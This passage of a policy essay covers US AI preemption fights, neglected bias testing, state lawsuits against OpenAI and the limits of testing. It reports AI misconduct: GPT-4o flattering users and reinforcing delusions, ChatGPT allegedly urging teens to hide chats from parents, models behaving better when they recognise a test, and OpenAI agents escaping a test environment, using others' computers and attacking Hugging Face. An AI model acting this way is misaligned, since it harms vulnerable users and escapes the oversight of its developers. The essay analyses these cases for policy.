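All three would displace much of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the bill is intended to displace. A narrow state law is easy to replace with a national one because it regulates a few companies on a subject the federal government considers its own responsibility. States have a stronger claim to keep regulating child protection. The White House (2026) said Congress should let states enforce their general child protection laws, although the administration had opposed particular AI child protection bills in Florida and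 Utah. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), a critic of preemption, cited that opposition as a reason to distrust the promised exemptions.

Overriding the state laws need not weaken protection if the federal law is at least as strong. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act draft would have required large developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) also includes sections on financial crime, impersonation of federal officials, workers' retraining and government censorship.

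The draft's definition of catastrophic risk resembles SB 53's but does not require a single incident. If a model acting without human oversight stole $1,000 from each of two million people in separate thefts, the $2 billion loss could count as a catastrophe under the draft but not under SB 53, unless a court treated the thefts as one incident. In the FRONTIER Act, the sponsors restored the single-incident condition and added help with cyber weapons to the definition.

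The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour, much of it over the preemption of state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed overriding the states, which he said had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the preemption. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but advised Congress not to pass it without narrowing the preemption and strengthening federal powers.

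OpenAI proposed something similar that June. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined its plan to copy the state laws into federal law and then override the state versions. The plan's definition of safety covers only weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself and loss of control, and leaves out discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Khan thinks this limit is defensible but convenient for OpenAI, because rules on the omitted harms would impose continuing costs on its products. Khan also warns that if Congress cancelled the state laws before the testing centre had working methods for measuring loss of control, neither level of government would have an effective rule.

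In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues. It keeps the catastrophic-risk provisions and drops those on fraud, work and censorship. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) gives the sponsors' reasons, which differ as Sunstein's theory would predict. Scott Franklin, a Republican, liked that the rules would exempt small companies. Erin Houchin, another Republican, pointed to an AI system that had just escaped its developer's test environment. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step.

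The bill would also limit officials' discretion, unlike the government's secretive review of advanced models in 2026. The commerce secretary could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless renewed, and the developer could demand a hearing and go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. But someone would still have to make a large value judgement, because the bill treats a level of protection as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

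The dispute over preemption continued after the bill was narrowed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) said the sponsors had dealt with some concerns, but it objected that the state laws would lapse at once while the private market for auditors would take years to develop. It also feared that loose drafting could cancel laws protecting patients and consumers. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

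The bargaining changed when Democrats won the House in November. On 19 November, Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal act but override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast notes that somebody would have to decide which law was more protective. SB 53 could survive if it was stronger in some respect, so the new majority may protect the states' catastrophic-risk laws better than their narrow scope did.

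### Attacks on a catastrophe-only agenda

Anthropic's support for SB 53 drew a partisan attack even though the law does not cover bias or misinformation. In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed it, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was using safety rules to hold back smaller competitors. He also said the company wanted to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states.

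Amodei answered that Anthropic preferred a national standard and that SB 53 spared smaller companies, because its main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This was a reasonable reply to the charge of capture, but the charge of wokeness was harder to answer by pointing to the law, since Sacks was attacking the politics of both Anthropic and California. Opponents who already distrust a law's supporters can connect it to a culture war even if its text is narrow.

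In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to spend on elections. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* reports that the committee's advocacy arm supports preemption even without new federal consumer protections, because it thinks laws on fraud and product liability already deal with AI's harms. Some of the committee's ads had little to do with AI safety and attacked Bores for his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works with immigration authorities.

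Supporters of regulation also raised money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. The donation may have helped protect catastrophic-risk laws in Congress, but it also gave Sacks's allies another reason to treat those laws as Anthropic's project.

In November 2026, critics ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, signed a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, organised the statement. The signers, who included Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build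 it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

This differed from Sacks's attack because many signers wanted more caution about catastrophe and were criticising the company's conduct. But it shows another weakness of a narrow coalition. If one company pays for much of the campaign for catastrophic-risk laws, doubts about that company can also hurt the laws. Anthropic's reputation mattered less to the alliance against preemption, because parents' groups and musicians had their own reasons for joining it.

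### Climate policy combined with social policy

Campaigners on climate change have faced the same choice between a narrow agenda and a broad one. Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2020) compared the two approaches in *Combining Climate, Economic, and Social Policy Builds Public Support for Climate Action in the US*. They showed hypothetical policy packages to about 2,500 Americans and varied the contents at random. Some packages contained only climate measures, such as clean energy standards, while others added social or economic measures. The random variation let the researchers estimate how much each measure raised or lowered support for the whole package.

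Adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee increased support, so additions do not always reduce it. This suggests that a bill on catastrophic AI risk might gain support from provisions on workers or children, which offer many voters something they want.

The experiment provides much less evidence about bias and misinformation. The additions that did well were material benefits, and no participant had to accept a contested judgement about speech. It also measured public opinion at one moment, whereas supporters of isolation worry about what a hostile majority will do later.

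The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is a partial test of whether combining measures in one law helps them last. Democrats combined climate spending with lower drug prices and new corporate taxes, and passed the act through the Senate by 51 votes to 50 without any Republican support. In July 2025, Republicans ended or shortened many of its clean energy tax credits but kept the new power it gave Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, to negotiate drug prices. They made these cuts in the same budget bill from which the Senate had just removed the ban on state AI laws. Being in a package helped the climate measures pass, but the popular drug provisions did not protect them from later cuts, and those cuts did not lead to the repeal of the rest of the act.

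### Gun research after 1996

Congress has also targeted a public health agency's research on a single contested subject. In the early 1990s, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) funded research on gun injuries, including a 1993 study that linked keeping a gun at home to a higher risk of homicide there. The National Rifle Association accused the agency of campaigning for gun control, and some Republicans wanted to abolish the CDC's injury centre.

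In 1996, Congress chose a narrower punishment, barring the CDC from using injury prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control" and cutting $2.6 million, the amount the agency had spent on gun research the year before. The injury centre stayed open and kept studying car crashes, falls and drowning.

The law prohibited advocacy and still allowed research, but officials feared provoking Congress again. Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a campaign group, calculated in 2013 that the CDC's funding for gun injury research had fallen by 96% since 1996. David Stark and Nigam Shah (2017) compared federal research spending on the 30 leading causes of death in the United States between 2004 and 2015. Gun violence received $22 million, or 1.6% of the $1.4 billion they would have expected from the number of deaths. Congress did not set aside new money for gun violence research until the 2020 budget,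 which gave the CDC and the National Institutes of Health a combined $25 million.

This case counts against the isolationists' premise that an attack on one subject will also damage the subjects handled alongside it. Legislators targeted gun research and left the rest of the centre's work alone, much as senators removed only the equity language from the 2024 AI Safety Institute bill. A joint AI testing body might likewise lose its bias tests but keep its weapons tests.

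The CDC, however, could absorb the loss much more easily than the US AI testing centre could. It was 50 years old, did work that many members of Congress valued, and had a budget of roughly $2 billion, of which $2.6 million was about a tenth of 1%. The same cut would take about a quarter of the centre's 2025 funding of $10 million. A small testing centre could also lose expertise that it could not easily replace if a few people resigned.

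Tests for catastrophic risks could also become politically contested. If AI companies persuaded Congress that tests for loss of control were a way of promoting regulation, legislators could forbid the testing centre to "advocate" regulation, and cautious officials might stop running the tests. Separating these tests from work on bias would not prevent this, and a centre that ran only catastrophic-risk tests would have no other popular work to keep it open.

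## What narrowing has left out

When Congress scared the CDC away from gun research, the agency survived, but no other federal body replaced the lost research. A harm that a government or company removes from its AI safety work can be neglected in the same way. Removing it does little damage if another regulator, court or team takes it over and has enough money and authority to deal with it. This mostly hasn't happened for bias. Harm to chatbot users has received more attention, most of it after people were hurt.

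| Harm | Where it was | Who deals with it now | Power over a model before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, in Britain | Among the first tests the AI Safety Institute planned | Programmes on fairness and AI assurance | None |
| Bias, in the EU | On the compulsory list in early drafts of the code of practice | Developers, and from December 2027 the rules on high-risk uses | A developer must act only if it judges the risk systemic |
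| Political persuasion | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's behaviour rules, misuse investigations and governance framework | No test result requires a delay |
| Harm to chatbot users | Outside most catastrophic frameworks from the start | Company tests, state laws and courts | The company decides |

### Where bias testing went

The difference in resources is clearest in Britain. When the government dropped bias from its institute's focus, it pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition for projects on particular uses of AI, such as recruitment. The competition offered up to £400,000 in total when it launched in 2023, while the institute has £66 million a year.

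NIST does not mention bias or harm to users when it describes the mandate of the US testing centre. Discrimination law still applies to AI, and courts have begun to use it. In May 2025, a federal judge let older job applicants bring a nationwide action against Workday, whose software screens applicants for many employers. Such a case can force a company to reveal how its system treats people. But the first applicant had sued in 2023, and the case concerns one company's hiring software rather than a general-purpose model.

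In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages one group even though nobody intended it. Algorithms are especially likely to discriminate this way. Dean Ball's argument that existing law can deal with such harms therefore depends partly on agencies that the administration has told to hold back. Private citizens can still sue, but they first have to discover that an algorithm rejected them.

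Researchers have kept working on bias. Silva and Oduro counted 1,778 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 that were mainly about fairness and discrimination, but only 67 of the ethics papers they counted were mainly audits of algorithms for bias. None of the 91 safety papers they found on evaluating harm and trustworthiness, a category that includes biased outputs, made race a main topic. Developers such as Anthropic still publish bias scores, but public bodies with early access to advanced models and a duty to look for bias in them have mostly disappeared.

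### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

A more powerful group of officials has taken up harm to chatbot users. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June, and Texas has also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

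The eight states' main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also accuse the company of using flattery and imitation of human emotion to make people dependent, collecting children's data without proper consent, and releasing models after too little safety testing. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told the chatbot, according to WGAU's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). The states still have to prove these allegations.

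OpenAI replied that its version for teenagers reduces their exposure to self-harm, violence and sexual content, and that users under 18 need a parent's permission. It also said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is little guide to the few who may spend hours on it, and the lawsuits focus most on those users. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company said that "no system can be perfect" and asked for industry-wide rules.

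Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, which is further evidence that protecting chatbot users is much less contested than testing for bias. They have considerable powers. In August, Meta agreed to new child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. But the settlement came three years after many of those states sued Meta in 2023, and an AI developer can release several generations of models in that time.

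Lawsuits about deception also give companies a reason to promise less, because doing so can reduce their legal risk. Florida tries to avoid this problem by arguing, in its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), that selling a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing" is itself an unfair practice. If courts accept that argument, developers will have a legal reason to test for harm to users even where no safety framework tells them to.

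### Whether a test could have caught the harm

OpenAI's own account of one failure suggests that better tests would have helped. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it more sycophantic. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened:

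1. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used in training. Together with other changes, this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.
2. The standard tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it.
3. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.
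4. The company released the update anyway, saw the problem within two days and began to withdraw it.

The tests that could block a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". That focus suits weapons and cyberattacks, where the danger comes from someone trying to misuse the model, but it misses the harm to lonely or delusional users who mean no harm and whom the model agrees with too much. Testing for this sycophancy was feasible, since researchers at Anthropic had published ways to measure it in 2023.

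Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch. Yet when it released a version of GPT-5 that August, it still had no tests for emotional reliance or for conversations with users who showed signs of psychosis or mania. It built both by October and ran them on the August version as well. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of answers that did not break its rules:

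| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, where the user expresses intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |

Only the self-harm test existed in August. The contrast exaggerates the value of having a test, because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its current models handled badly, so low first scores were likely. Human judgement was also less favourable than the automated scores. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. Clinicians agreed with each other about an answer only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, the August version failed often enough on these cases that a test could have revealed the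 problem before release.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 people would include about 15 such users, too few to affect the average rating, so an ordinary user trial would probably have missed harms to them. A service with 100 million weekly users would have 150,000 such users.

Harm that develops over weeks is harder to test for. Florida describes how ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the conversations and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Developers can measure the same rates in long simulated conversations, but they must also distinguish encouragement from the reinforcement of a delusion. OpenAI calls recognising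 risks that become clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

No frontier framework required a test for sycophancy in April 2025, and harm to one user at a time does not meet the severity criterion in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that OpenAI nevertheless wrote in that framework, "we build for safety at every step". California's later law on companion chatbots requires a plan for responding to suicidal users but no testing before release. In the EU, a developer can decide that harm to individual users is not a systemic risk of its model.

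OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, had a rule against sycophancy. The rule did not help because nobody checked before launch whether the model followed it. In the same month, OpenAI moved persuasion from its Preparedness Framework to its rules on behaviour. The sycophancy failure shows that moving a risk this way may achieve little if nobody tests for it.

Including a risk in a framework does not guarantee that it will be tested thoroughly either. Florida alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for one week in 2024, instead of the months it needed, to launch it the day before Google's competing model. According to the complaint, the team responsible for catastrophic risks later described the process as "squeezed".

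### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other harms

Critics of isolation also worry that attention to catastrophe draws concern away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Each participant in the main groups read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

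Reading about existential risk made participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it raised their estimate of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

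One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Hoes is suitably modest in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

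These experiments measure public concern, which has no fixed limit. A participant can give every risk the highest rating, but funders have limited money, and an engineer who works on cyber tests all year has no time for bias tests. Officials and foundations decide how to divide that money and time, and five headlines are little evidence of how they choose.

The research shares in *Whose Safety?* come closer to measuring effort. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts:

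| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety papers | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics papers | 318 (about 5%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 |

Safety research does not seem to have displaced ethics research overall, since ethics research nearly quadrupled while safety research grew even faster. At the machine learning and language conferences, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, which is a small sign of displacement. A count of papers also cannot rule out that ethics research would have grown more if safety had attracted less interest.

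The papers also do not show that catastrophic evaluations took effort away from work on bias and fairness. Almost three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability, attempts to break models' safeguards, or alignment training. Only 11 were mainly about evaluating dangerous capabilities, and one was about biological risk. Companies and government institutes do most of that testing, so evidence of displacement would have to come from their budgets, which a count of conference papers leaves out. Those budgets might show, for example, that a company moved staff from fairness to cyber tests. Britain's institute gained money while it lost its bias work, but nobody has shown that the money would otherwise have gone to bias.

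### Dangers that are hard to demonstrate

Narrowing can also leave out risks that everyone agrees would be catastrophic. The American testing centre's instruction to focus on "demonstrable" risks favours dangers that testers can produce on demand. In a cyber test, they give a model flawed software and see whether the attack it writes works. Loss of control is harder to show because it depends partly on a model's tendencies, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

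The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provided a demonstration, but only by causing real damage. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of them when Hugging Face reported the attack days later. The complaint also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped the test environment and were using other people's computers.

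California is trying to win a case, so it has reason to call the attack "entirely foreseeable". If the earlier signs existed, though, careful monitoring could have revealed part of the danger before anyone outside the company was harmed. A mandate limited to demonstrated risks suits a government that would rather miss a danger than raise a false alarm. It gives officials little reason to monitor for early signs, and without monitoring the risk stays undemonstrated.

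State prosecutors have not kept to this limit. In August, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the incident, and six of the eight states that sued in October had signed the letter. Their lawsuits cover rogue agents as well as suicidal users, and Iowa included a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents. These officials can treat both harms as failures to protect the public because their powers come from general laws, but they too became involved only after the attack.

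Slow harms are difficult to demonstrate because detecting a small increase in harm takes a large, long study. Suppose that a year of heavy chatbot use raised the share of people with a serious emotional dependence from 1% to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, researchers would need to follow two groups of about 7,700 people each for a year. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model. Among 100 million users, the same increase would mean 500,000 more people with a serious dependence. The gradual breakdown of society that Kasirzadeh describes would be even harder to detect, because many companies' products would contribute to it.

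Researchers' choice of methods widens this gap. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, while about 1% studied people and 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems. Automated tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they cannot measure how months of conversation affect a person.

### When a specialist body is enough

Defenders of isolation reply that a specialist body need not cover every harm. An aviation regulator can leave food poisoning to food inspectors. Similarly, they argue, a weapons laboratory should not have to study teenagers' emotional dependence, and its staff would probably do it badly. EPIC makes a related point about Florida's lawsuit, that "no law has an AI exemption", so other officials can already act.

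The reply holds when another body is responsible for the harm, has the money, specialists and authority to deal with it, and can act in time. A court may be enough if it can compensate the victims and change the company's behaviour, as it might after a chatbot gives bad tax advice. A court is not enough for suicide or a large cyberattack, where someone needs access to the model before release and the power to delay the release. The checklist for a working second track includes much the same requirements.

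Self-harm now comes closest to meeting these conditions, since OpenAI has clinicians and regular tests and the states can punish failures, although no outside body can stop a release. Bias in hiring and lending only partly meets them, because courts can act on particular decisions but few public officials examine the models. Loss of control belongs on the specialist body's list, so the reply does not justify leaving it out. Britain's institute tests for it, but in the United States the September accord leaves much of that work to the companies and auditors they hire.
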